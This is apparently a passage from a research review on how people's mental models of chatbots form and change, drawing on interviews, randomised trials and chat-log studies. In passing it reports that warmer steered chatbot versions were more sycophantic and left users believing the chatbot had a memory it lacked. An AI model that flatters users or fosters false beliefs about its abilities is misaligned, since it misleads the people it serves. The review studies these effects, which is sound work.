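| Agent | Through the chatbot to the booking service, without involving the parent company | 9 | The user may forget that the parent company could keep the data |

All 21 participants held the agent model for ChatGPT. This model leaves out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. The participants had noticed the Expedia logo on the screen, so they knew where the hotel search was going. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

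People with the same mental model could make opposite choices. Two participants thought of Gemini and Google as one entity, but one refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's privacy record, while the other was not very concerned because Google was a familiar company.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. (Another passage in the paper gives the figure for Gemini as 14 of 15.) Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to participants' simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT, but their data on individual participants cast some doubt on this. Of the nine people who held the agent model for both chatbots, eight had concerns about Gemini and only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Something besides the mental model must explain that gap, possibly Google's reputation or a difference in the task. Gemini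 appeared to complete the booking, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish it. Wang and colleagues also did not find a strong link between participants' mental models and the privacy notices they wanted.

A sample of 21 is also too small to show how common each model is. Even a random sample of that size would miss a model held by one user in 20 about a third of the time (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). The nine people who held the agent model for Gemini would be compatible with a true share of about a quarter to nearly two-thirds of users. Wang and colleagues recruited volunteers, which adds uncertainty. Interviews can show that a model exists and how its parts fit together, but a survey is needed to estimate how many people hold it.

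Some participants may have formed these models during the interview. Asked where his data had gone, one man said "I'm guessing it went to Google", and his drawing included an entity marked with a question mark. People who have never thought about where their data goes will usually draw something if a researcher asks, and may have forgotten it a week later. Researchers could check for this by repeating the exercise after a few weeks, or by testing whether a person's drawing predicts which details they withhold from a chatbot.

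### How experienced users and novices explain errors

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people talk to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, which gave them replies that made no sense. People with a computer science background or consistent previous use of language models interpreted the nonsense as an error, while novices thought the model was acting on its own.

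The nonsense also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT. It had seemed polite and soothing, but now it seemed like either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. According to Ammari and colleagues' account of the study, the experienced users went back to thinking of it as a machine and carried on. The novices' reaction fits the older finding that people tend to see a mind in a device that malfunctions.

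Experienced users may have seen errors as errors from the start, so novices won't necessarily learn to do so by using chatbots. The experienced group included people with computer science training, who may have understood such failures before they opened ChatGPT. The difference between the groups may also reflect who keeps using chatbots. Suppose 100 people try one, and 40 see nonsense as an error while 60 see it as the system acting on its own. If half of the 60 are unsettled and give up, and everyone else continues, 40 of the remaining 70 users see nonsense as an error. Their share has risen from 40 to 57 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

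Most errors are less obvious than nonsense, and there is less evidence that regular users learn from them. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but few could describe a specific case, and the experience did not deter them. They tended to check an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences, so they would probably miss an error that agreed with their beliefs on a minor subject.

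Degachi and colleagues' participants had regularly used chatbots for search over the previous year and rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average, but most understood the system too vaguely to explain how it had handled a particular search. To test whether showing more of the process would help, the researchers had each participant use four interfaces. One showed only the answer, another added links to its sources, a third also showed the search query that the software had generated, and the fourth also showed whether the answer appeared in the sources. The extra information made participants' expectations more stable but lowered their satisfaction. It helped them interpret what the system was doing only when their mental model was already fairly complete.

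The Searchlight survey had similar results on a larger scale. *How do people think AI works?* reports that 27 per cent of regular users chose the next-word explanation, almost the same as the 28 per cent of all respondents who did. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know that chatbots can make things up (52 per cent against 49), but the gap is too small to mean much. Frequent users were more likely to know that the system had learned from huge amounts of text. They may have learned this by using chatbots, or the interest that made them frequent users may also have led them to read about the technology.

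### Older adults

Before language-model chatbots existed, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put Amazon Echo Dot smart speakers in older adults' homes for the study *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*. Participants shifted between treating the speaker as a friend and as a box, so a single interview might capture only one of the theories a person uses. These shifts may have little to do with age. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compares heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, describes a fluid continuum between assistant and companion.

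Zubatiy and colleagues look back on more than eight years of their own research, which began with smart speakers that did not use language models. They placed Google Home devices with 26 pairs of people for ten weeks. Each pair was an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. The devices logged 9,328 interactions. Participants spoke to the device as if it were a being and wanted it to be more of a conversation partner. When one user said it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker replied, "I don't know how to help with that".

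Seven pairs also took part in a 20-week trial of spoken medication reminders. About 38 per cent of the interactions arose from misunderstandings. People asked questions such as "Are you sure I have not taken it", and they told the speaker about changed schedules and pill organisers as if it would take this into account in future, which it could not do. The researchers inferred the same learner theory from what people did, which avoids the risk that participants make up a theory for an interviewer. However, some may have explained themselves out of habit, without expecting the speaker to remember. Participants' cognitive impairment also makes it unsafe to generalise to other older adults, who might more easily remember that an earlier explanation had not helped.

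The same researchers are now studying a language-model chatbot called Robin with older adults who live independently in an assisted living community. Robin runs on Echo Dot speakers and starts a conversation twice a day, at times the participant chooses. It draws on a profile of the person's hobbies and preferences, so the belief that the speaker knows something about its user is now partly true. Some conversations have lasted more than five minutes and included dozens of turns. Alexa's standard features remain available on the same speaker, so participants also have to work out what each system can do.

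The study is at an early stage, but participants have already shown different expectations. One asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" A former English teacher said that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a series of study guides. Although she compared Robin to a person, her comparison is useful for predicting that the machine will talk fluently about a book it hasn't read closely. *Interactive Communication* (2025), a review, describes research in which other older adults expected companion robots built on language models to engage actively with them, adapt to them, protect their privacy and show empathy. People can want a robot to show empathy without believing that it feels anything.

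Comparing Robin's users with the earlier Google Home pairs can't show how language models have changed older people's theories, because the two groups also differ in health and living arrangements. Following the same people over time is more likely to reveal a change. Zubatiy and colleagues now talk to participants every week instead of only at the end of the study, so they could record whether someone who first asks if Robin will "just work" explains it differently a few months later.

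## Randomised trials in which adults chat for days or weeks

Interviewing the same people every week can show that their beliefs about a chatbot have changed, but not that using it caused the change, since a new version or news about AI may be responsible. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, and they live through the same weeks. Any later difference between them is therefore due to the treatment, luck or uneven drop-out. But a trial can only show the effects of what researchers vary, and so far they have mostly varied the kind of chatbot or conversation, and rarely whether people used a chatbot at all.

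### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, who matched the census in age, gender and race, and asked them to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person talked to one of five versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which ranged from cold and formal to openly relationship-seeking.

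The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it processed text:

steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, until adding it made the warm reply more probable and subtracting it made the distant one more probable. The five versions used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. They used a vector instead of simply telling the model to be friendly because users can often persuade a chatbot to drop its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered versions barely changed, while models with only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

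The trial also randomised whether each participant discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot received notes from earlier chats. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one chat, 1,820 reached the end of the month.

At the end of each week, participants rated their chatbot on a scale from 0 (more like a tool) to 100 (more like a friend). People who used one of the two warm versions gave ratings 14.5 points higher on average than people who used one of the two cold ones (95 per cent confidence interval 11.7 to 17.3). On average, participants still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. The ratings showed no significant trend across the four weekly measurements, and Kirk and colleagues infer that people formed their view in the first week and kept it. Since nobody answered this question before the end of that week, the trial can't show how the view formed.

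In the first chat, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth chat the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions became slightly less engaging with each session, while the cold ones became more engaging by about the same amount. This novelty effect left the friend-or-tool ratings largely unchanged, so people can evidently lose interest in a chatbot without changing their minds about whether it is a friend or a tool.

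### Belief in AI consciousness

At the end of the month, participants answered questions about AI assistants in general. One question was about how conscious the assistants seem. Five others were about whether they really are conscious in a fundamental sense, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, feel upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. People who had used the warm versions scored 11.0 points higher on the first question, but only 4.9 points higher on the other five combined. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious.

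Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single session with one of the five versions. When they answered the same questions about a month later, the warm versions had raised belief in real consciousness by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

Timing is another possible explanation. The month-long group answered on the day of their last chat, while the one-chat group answered about a month after theirs. A single chat might shift people's beliefs for a day or two before the effect wears off, which researchers could test by asking some people immediately after one chat. The comparison between the two samples is also weaker than the comparisons within each. The researchers recruited both from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one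 chat or a month of them, so the longer study may have attracted people with more interest in AI. Finally, an effect can be significant in one sample and not in another without the two effects being reliably different, so the 4-point gap between them needs its own test.

Even if the gap is real, the trial measured the effect of the chatbot's design under repeated use, not the effect of use itself. Participants answered the questions about consciousness only at the end, so nobody knows whether their belief rose or fell during the month. The table shows three invented outcomes that would each produce a gap of 5 points if belief had started at 20 points in every group.

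| What a month of use does | Cold versions at the end | Warm versions at the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises belief, but only with warm versions | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Lowers belief, but only with cold versions | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Lowers belief with both | 10 | 15 | 5 |

In the bottom row, familiarity makes everyone more sceptical, and a chatbot's warm manner only slows this. Surveys that link frequent use with belief in AI consciousness can't show which row is correct either, because believers may simply use chatbots more. Measuring the belief before the first chat would have distinguished between the three rows, but ruling out the influence of that month's news would also have required a group without a chatbot.

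The researchers had trained the vector to bring out simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, so some participants spent a month with a warm chatbot that talked as if it had a life of its own. They may have been persuaded by these claims rather than by anything they worked out from using it. The warm versions were also more sycophantic. On the researchers' tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants encountered. A warm version would therefore have disagreed less with a user who already suspected that it was conscious.

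The effect of ordinary chatbots is probably smaller than the 4.9-point difference between the trial's warm and cold versions. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer, with the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. The warm versions in the trial averaged 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, a difference of 1.5. If belief rises linearly with λ, which fits the trend the researchers found, each unit adds about 3.3 points (4.9 ÷ 1.5). A month with a typical 2025 chatbot would then leave belief about 0.9 points higher than a month with the unsteered model. If chatbots keep getting warmer, however, they could raise the population's beliefs from year to year, which would appear in repeated surveys as a period effect.

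The trial also asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations, which, unlike consciousness, can be roughly checked. People whose chatbot had notes from earlier chats gave an average of 84 out of 100, and those whose chatbot had none gave 33, so participants could broadly tell the difference. But even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with warm versions rated it 13 points more personalised. The friendly manner apparently led some of them to believe the chatbot had a memory that it lacked.

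Participants could also choose to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot before the researchers shut it down. After a month, 44 per cent did so. The odds were twice as high as after a single chat, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of the one-chat group said goodbye. If Heyselaar is right that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, the one-month group should have said goodbye less often. However, the two groups were again not randomly assigned, and people have less reason to say goodbye to a chatbot they have met only once.

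### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become closer to a chatbot that knows things about them. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, analysed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot kept no information between sessions, another received a summary of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant filled in beforehand.

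Ratings of the chatbot rose from session to session in all three groups, at rates that did not differ significantly. The effect sizes per session (Cohen's *d*, which expresses a change in standard deviations) were 0.19 for closeness, 0.15 for competence and 0.12 for usefulness. Over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, these add up to about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

Those totals should be read with care too, because Akbulut and colleagues divided by the scatter that remains after their model has allowed for differences between people. Dividing by the spread across the whole sample, which is more common, would give smaller numbers. For closeness, participants chose between seven pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles, one standing for themselves and the other for the AI. The typical participant moved up by 0.15 of a picture per session, or 0.6 over the five days, which is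 roughly a quarter of the standard deviation between people of about 2.2 pictures.

People came to feel closer even to the version that started afresh every day, so the chatbot did not need to remember them to have this effect. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial randomised only the type of personalisation and gave everyone the same number of sessions, so the rise over time has no comparison group. If everyone took the topics in the order the researchers list them, people began by describing an ideal relationship and ended by planning a difficult conversation, for which a chatbot's advice is more obviously useful, and this could explain some of the increases. The analysis also left out about a tenth of those who started, mostly because they missed a session, and their opinion of the chatbot may in some cases have been falling.

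The trial did not measure the quality of the chatbot's advice, so it cannot show whether participants were right to see the chatbot as more competent over time. Participants had little chance to judge the advice themselves. Someone who planned a difficult conversation, for example, would not know whether the plan was good until they had the conversation, and by then the trial would be over. Errors they didn't notice would have raised their confidence just as correct answers did.

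### The paperclip task

After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept bad suggestions from an AI assistant. They asked participants for up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip and offered 10 cents for each, plus 2 dollars if every use on the list was valid. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an assistant. Ten were possible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers counted how many of the impossible ones each person submitted.

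The payment gave people a strong reason to be careful. Someone with ten uses they were sure of would earn 3 dollars. Adding a doubtful one would bring in 3.10 if it proved valid but only 1 dollar if it did not, so it was worth adding only if its chance of being valid, *q*, satisfied

3.10*q* + 1.00(1 − *q*) > 3.00

which means that *q* had to exceed 95 per cent. A participant who had worked this out and still submitted "slicing loaves of bread" must have been very sure of it, though many people presumably copied suggestions without doing the sum. (The researchers paid everyone the full bonus in the end.)

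The groups did not differ significantly in how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Relative to the version that kept no information, the effect was *d* = 0.05 for the chatbot with summaries and *d* = 0.07 for the one with a profile. People who had used the version with summaries accepted slightly more of the possible suggestions, about half a suggestion more per person, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests.

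Personalisation made no detectable difference to over-reliance. It is unknown whether five days of use did, because participants took the test only once and all of them had chatted first. The researchers had also written the suggestions in advance, so the task measured trust in an unfamiliar assistant more than trust in the chatbot participants had come to know. The scoring is also open to dispute, because participants who accepted two of the "impossible" uses for a paperclip may have known that they were possible. A straightened steel paperclip can replace a compass needle if someone magnetises it, and people have picked deadbolt locks with paperclips.

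### Why the ratings moved differently

People in the DeepMind trial found their chatbot more useful with every session. In the British trial, helpfulness ratings stayed stable over the month, but participants felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues asked them each week whether they felt connected to the AI, whether it seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings, and whether it really understood them. The combined score fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions.

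The conflict is greater for conversations on similar subjects. In the British trial, helpfulness ratings for emotional chats fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for policy chats, or about 5 points between the first session and the twentieth. Emotional chats are closer than policy chats to the relationship advice that the DeepMind participants found increasingly useful.

The most likely explanation is that the trials covered different stretches of time. The five DeepMind sessions would all fit into the first week of the British trial. Participants in the British trial did not say how well the chatbot understood them until after that week. A chatbot could seem to improve for a week as people learn what to ask it, and then become repetitive. The British participants did rate helpfulness after every chat, including the early ones, but a straight line fitted to twenty sessions can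 hide a small rise at the beginning. Kirk and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check the first five sessions separately.

Differences in the chats may also matter. The DeepMind sessions were longer, which gave the chatbot more room to deal with a personal problem. That chatbot was instructed to keep replies short, build on what the user said and avoid escalating the emotion. The researchers added the last rule after the chatbot escalated the emotion in a pilot. The British participants used a 2024 model, and half of them debated policy with a chatbot that always argued in favour of the proposal.

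The questions also differed. People can feel close to something and still feel that it doesn't understand them. In the British trial, participants' sadness at the end of the week's chats grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined, though most of that growth came in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

The decline in how understood participants felt is the more interesting of the two results for the study of folk theories. Participants could have been learning the chatbot's limits, or they could equally have been bored. Neither trial asked them to predict what the chatbot would get wrong, which could have distinguished these explanations.

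### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days or to spend the time on word games such as Wordle. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about how much they thought the chatbot or the games had experience, agency, consciousness and a human likeness. The researchers averaged the answers into an anthropomorphism score.

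People who said on the first day, before they knew which task they would get, that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment later saw Replika as more human. The rank correlation (rho) was 0.40, compared with just 0.03 for loneliness, measured with a standard 20-question scale. With 78 people, these estimates are rough. The plausible range is about 0.2 to 0.6 for the wish to connect and about −0.2 to 0.25 for loneliness, so a weak link with loneliness remains possible.

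This refines the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo that people see human traits in things partly because they want company. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness is a poor measure of that motive, because people who have been lonely for a long time may stop seeking contact. Using a chatbot may also affect the motive. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish to connect than the word-game group (1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the groups did not differ on day 1 or day 21. If wanting company makes a chatbot seem more human, and chatting makes people want company, the two could strengthen each other, though the day 21 result suggests that any such loop was short-lived.

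Guingrich and Graziano don't report whether Replika came to seem more human over the three weeks. They tested for differences between the groups over time in loneliness, social health, the wish to connect and the perceived effects on relationships, but they give no average anthropomorphism scores for the three dates and no test of whether these changed. The correlation between anthropomorphism and the wish to connect stayed fairly steady, at 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38, but this doesn't show whether average anthropomorphism changed, because the correlations would have been exactly the same if every participant's score had risen by a full point between day 7 and day 21.

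Participants also anthropomorphised the word games to some extent. Few people can seriously believe that a crossword feels hunger, one of the capacities on the questionnaire, though other items, such as "apathetic" or "responsive", are easier to apply to a game. A moderate score for Replika may therefore reflect a good deal of loose or playful answering as well as real belief. Researchers who use such scales without a comparison like the word games could easily overestimate how many people think a chatbot has a mind.

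Much of the variation came from what people already thought. Guingrich and Graziano fitted two statistical models to 29 characteristics recorded on day 1. In both, people who already credited AI with agency, or who had a more favourable attitude to it, later anthropomorphised Replika more. In one model, older participants also scored higher, by 0.04 points per year of age on a seven-point scale, or 1.2 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. But that model used 20 predictors for 78 people, which makes chance findings likely. The other, more conservative model kept only six predictors, and age was not one of them.

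Most people stopped using Replika when the researchers stopped paying them. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the app after the trial, while 40 of the 65 word-game players said they had kept playing. A study of existing Replika users would have included only people like those 14, whose beliefs may have been unusual from the start.

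### More emotional use of familiar chatbots

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) came closest to both varying how much people used a chatbot and measuring their opinions beforehand. In July and August 2024, the researchers asked 89 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. Another 60 people kept using AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health conditions and previous use of AI.

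The active users' ratings of how human-like their chatbot was rose by 23 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent in the comparison group. The difference of 15 percentage points was not significant, and its confidence interval of −6 to 35 is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. The ChatGPT users' ratings rose significantly more than the comparison group's, but only 23 people were assigned to ChatGPT, and the researchers made many comparisons. Percentages also exaggerate changes at the bottom of a scale, since moving from 1 to 2 out of 5 counts as a 100 per cent rise and moving from 4 to 5 as a 25 per cent rise.

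Perceived empathy rose by 35 per cent among active users and 9 per cent in the comparison group. This does not necessarily mean that a misconception was growing. Of the 59 active users who perceived more empathy and thought that the chatbot's emotional intelligence met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or none. These 22 may simply have learned, correctly, that a chatbot can produce comforting replies, which would help them predict its behaviour. A score for perceived empathy does not show whether they also came to believe that the chatbot felt something for them.

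In this trial, attachment to the chatbot rose more among active users than in the comparison group, but the increase was smaller for people who had already been using AI more than once a week. Chandra and colleagues suggest that regular users know more about what chatbots can and cannot do. This is one of the few hints from the trials that experience protects people from becoming too attached, but the trial did not randomly assign prior experience. The regular users may always have been less inclined to get attached to a machine, or the novelty may have worn off for them before the trial began. Regular users also reported a larger increase in withdrawal, one of the symptoms of dependence that the researchers measured.

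### Questions the trials leave open

None of these trials compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't and measured what both groups believed about chatbots before and after.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Minimum chat time requested | First rating of the chatbot as friend-like, close or human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | About 2 to 3 hours over four weeks | End of the first week |
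| Akbulut and colleagues | Type of personalisation | About an hour and a half over five days | After the first session |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3.5 hours over three weeks | Day 7 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Daily emotional chats or usual use | About 6 hours over five weeks | Start of the trial |

Guingrich and Graziano had the most suitable groups, but the group that played word games rated the games, not Replika. Both groups answered questions about their attitudes to AI in all four surveys. Comparing those answers would show whether three weeks with a chatbot changes people's view of AI in general, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

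More importantly, no trial asked participants how chatbots work, such as whether a chatbot looks up stored answers or builds them word by word, or whether it learns from what they type. Participants instead said how close, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed. The trials therefore provide no evidence on whether using a chatbot corrects the most common folk theories about how chatbots work. Adding the multiple-choice question from the Searchlight survey at the start and end would have taken each participant about a minute. No trial tested whether participants could predict their chatbot's mistakes, either.

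The trials also provide little evidence about age differences. All the participants were adults, with an average age of 34 in both the DeepMind and Replika trials, and most of those in the trial of emotional use were between 25 and 44. Kirk and colleagues' sample matched the UK population in age, and their results held up when they adjusted for age. But this adjustment shows only that age does not explain the difference between the warm and cold versions. To find out whether a warm chatbot affects a 70-year-old's beliefs more than a 20-year-old's, the researchers would need to estimate the effect separately for each age group.

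The longest of these trials required only six hours of chatting over five weeks, which someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour a day would reach in under two weeks. Extending a trial to years would be difficult. About 9 per cent of the people who began chatting in the British trial left during its four weeks. At that monthly rate, only about a tenth would remain after two years (0.91²⁴ ≈ 0.10), and they would hardly be typical. Researchers also couldn't expect a comparison group to avoid chatbots for years when employers, schools and phones supply them.

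Researchers could instead pay a random half of regular users to stop for a few months. That would be easier to arrange, but it would reveal only the beliefs that depend on continued use. A misconception that someone picked up in their first week and never questioned would persist through the break, so the trial would not detect it. For now, researchers have to infer the effects of years of use from panels without random assignment.

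## Panels, chat logs and forum posts from ordinary use

Panels that ask chatbot users about their beliefs have mostly lasted three weeks to three months, about as long as the trials. Chat logs and forum posts go back to ChatGPT's launch, but they contain only what people typed to chatbots or posted about them, so researchers have to infer users' beliefs from what they wrote.

### Meeting a second chatbot

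Someone who already uses a chatbot brings a mental model to the next one. Hwang, Li and colleagues studied this with American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). Participants rated their own companion, then chatted once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After each chat, they rated Study Bot on the same scales. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the fourth.

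The table gives the average gap between the two sets of ratings, mostly on seven-point scales. A positive number means participants rated their own companion higher.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 95 | 91 | 84 |
| Gap in anthropomorphism | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Gap in agency | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Gap in experience | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

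In the first week, participants rated Study Bot almost as human-like as the companion chatbot they already knew. Their ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on every measure, so they apparently carried over their view of the old chatbot to the new one. A week later, the gap between the two chatbots' anthropomorphism ratings had grown by about half a point, and then it narrowed again.

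Hwang and colleagues conclude that the ratings were converging, and estimate that most would match after two to four more chats. They based that estimate on a U-shaped curve fitted to a handful of weekly averages. On the same curve, Study Bot's ratings would pass those of people's own companions soon after and keep rising. The week 4 gap in anthropomorphism was not statistically significant, but its plausible range runs from about zero to more than half a point, so the ratings may still have been some way apart.

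Dropout can't easily explain the narrowing. The number of participants fell from 95 in week 2 to 84 in week 4. If nobody returned after missing a week, dropout alone could have cut the average gap from 0.67 to 0.27 only if the 11 who left had gaps about 3.5 points wider than everyone else's. It is more plausible that Study Bot changed. From the second session onwards it received the text of the participant's earlier chats, so by week 4 it had three conversations to draw on and may actually have behaved more like a companion.

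The gap in experience hardly changed. Participants readily believed that an unfamiliar chatbot, Study Bot, could plan and remember, but they attributed less feeling to it than to their own companion. This may be because the chatbots had different manners, since the researchers had instructed Study Bot only to be a companion that listens and keeps its replies short.

### Trust and closeness over several weeks

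People's views of the same chatbot can change in opposite directions, which an average can hide. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 20 to 30 to use My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, however they liked for four weeks in 2024. All had little previous experience of it, and 25 answered all three rounds of open questions. Some found My AI more natural to talk to over time and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed its mistakes, its adverts and how little they knew about what happened to their data. Nobody described a strong social bond with My AI, and several said they would stop using it because they didn't trust it.

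Participants judged My AI differently depending on what they thought it was. Those who treated it as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot forgave imprecise answers. Most found it helpful for everyday matters such as recommendations, but many would not rely on it for scientific facts. The surveys recorded how much people trusted My AI but not how often it was right. So although this selective trust seems sensible, we can't tell whether the people who lost trust understood My AI better than those who gained it.

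Studies of older chatbots found opposite trends in how people's feelings develop. According to Tilburg University, its researchers Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had over a hundred people, mostly students, talk to the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku every other day for three weeks. In their 2021 results, ratings of qualities such as intimacy and empathy fell with each of the seven chats. Participants felt little friendship for Mitsuku and enjoyed the chats less once it became predictable. By contrast, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) and found that relationships formed gradually, though with a lot of variation between people. Technical faults and unpredictable events could set a relationship back.

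*Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024) notes that laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals in everyday life contradict each other in this way. Selection probably explains part of the conflict. The Mitsuku participants kept talking to a chatbot because a study required it, so their ratings include those of people who would otherwise have given up after one chat. People who choose Replika are more likely to want a companion already. For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve and colleagues selected for closeness even more directly by interviewing 18 people who had already developed a relationship with a chatbot. Such interviews are a good way to learn what these relationships are like, but not how often they form.

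### How newcomers shift an average

Chat logs let researchers follow thousands of people without asking them to recall their use or keep answering surveys. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of the sample would be new users. They then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

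Over those six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 per cent of Copilot conversations, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Changes across all users were about three times as large as changes within individuals, whose sentences, for example, grew 6 to 10 per cent longer. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the overall trends mainly to newcomers, who used Copilot differently from the start.

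Newcomers can shift the average belief in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in January, and 600 of them think it looks up stored answers. By June another 1,000 people have joined, and 300 of them think so. The share of users who hold this belief has fallen from 60% to 45%, although nobody has changed their mind.

| | Users | Believe in stored answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January users, in January | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
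| January users, in June | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Newcomers, in June | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Everyone, in June | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |

If newcomers make up a share *w* of all users and nobody leaves or changes their mind, then

change in average = *w* × (newcomers' average − earlier users' average)

which here is 0.5 × (30 − 60), or −15 points. Researchers who surveyed users in January and June might conclude that people had learned from experience. The fall could even conceal growing confusion. If 100 of the original users had adopted the mistaken belief by June, the overall share would be 50 per cent, still 10 points lower than in January. Newcomers who knew less than the early enthusiasts would have the opposite effect and hide real learning.

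The difference between the most and least active Copilot users was about ten times as large as the change in individual users over time. From their earliest conversations, the most active users wrote longer sentences and brought more complex tasks. In surveys such as Searchlight's, differences in knowledge between frequent and occasional users may likewise have existed from the start.

Hicke and Tomlinson point out that individuals could still have changed in different directions that cancelled out, as Landerberg's participants did. The logs also end after six months, so they don't cover any later change.

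### Settled wording and wider use

WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) uses 139,535 of these conversations, from 7,955 users, to study how habits form. The researchers separated what each person asked for from the wording around the request, such as "please" or "can you". People kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, but their wording settled within three to five conversations. According to formulas fitted to long-term users, the average person had made about 14 kinds of request by the twentieth conversation, using only three or four kinds of wording.

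People also tended to reuse their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 per cent of later ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues call this priming, but people who are polite to everyone would produce the same pattern. Their statistical model gives each user a separate baseline, but whether someone wrote "please" early on is also fixed for each user, so the model can't separate the influence of those first conversations from an existing habit. The researchers accept that their data cannot establish causes.

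Different users' wording did not become more alike with practice, though it might have if everyone were learning the same way to address a chatbot. But people's wording did change when they switched models. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, the first chats with GPT-4 differed from the last chats with GPT-3.5 more than those last chats differed from each other. Some of this difference might have arisen anyway, because the chats before and after the switch were further apart in time. A fairer test would make the same comparison for people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

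Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, who requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Users addressed ChatGPT in a human-like way, such as by calling it "you" or greeting it, in 20 to 30 per cent of exchanges throughout the period, while ChatGPT's own human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from 30 to about 60 per cent.

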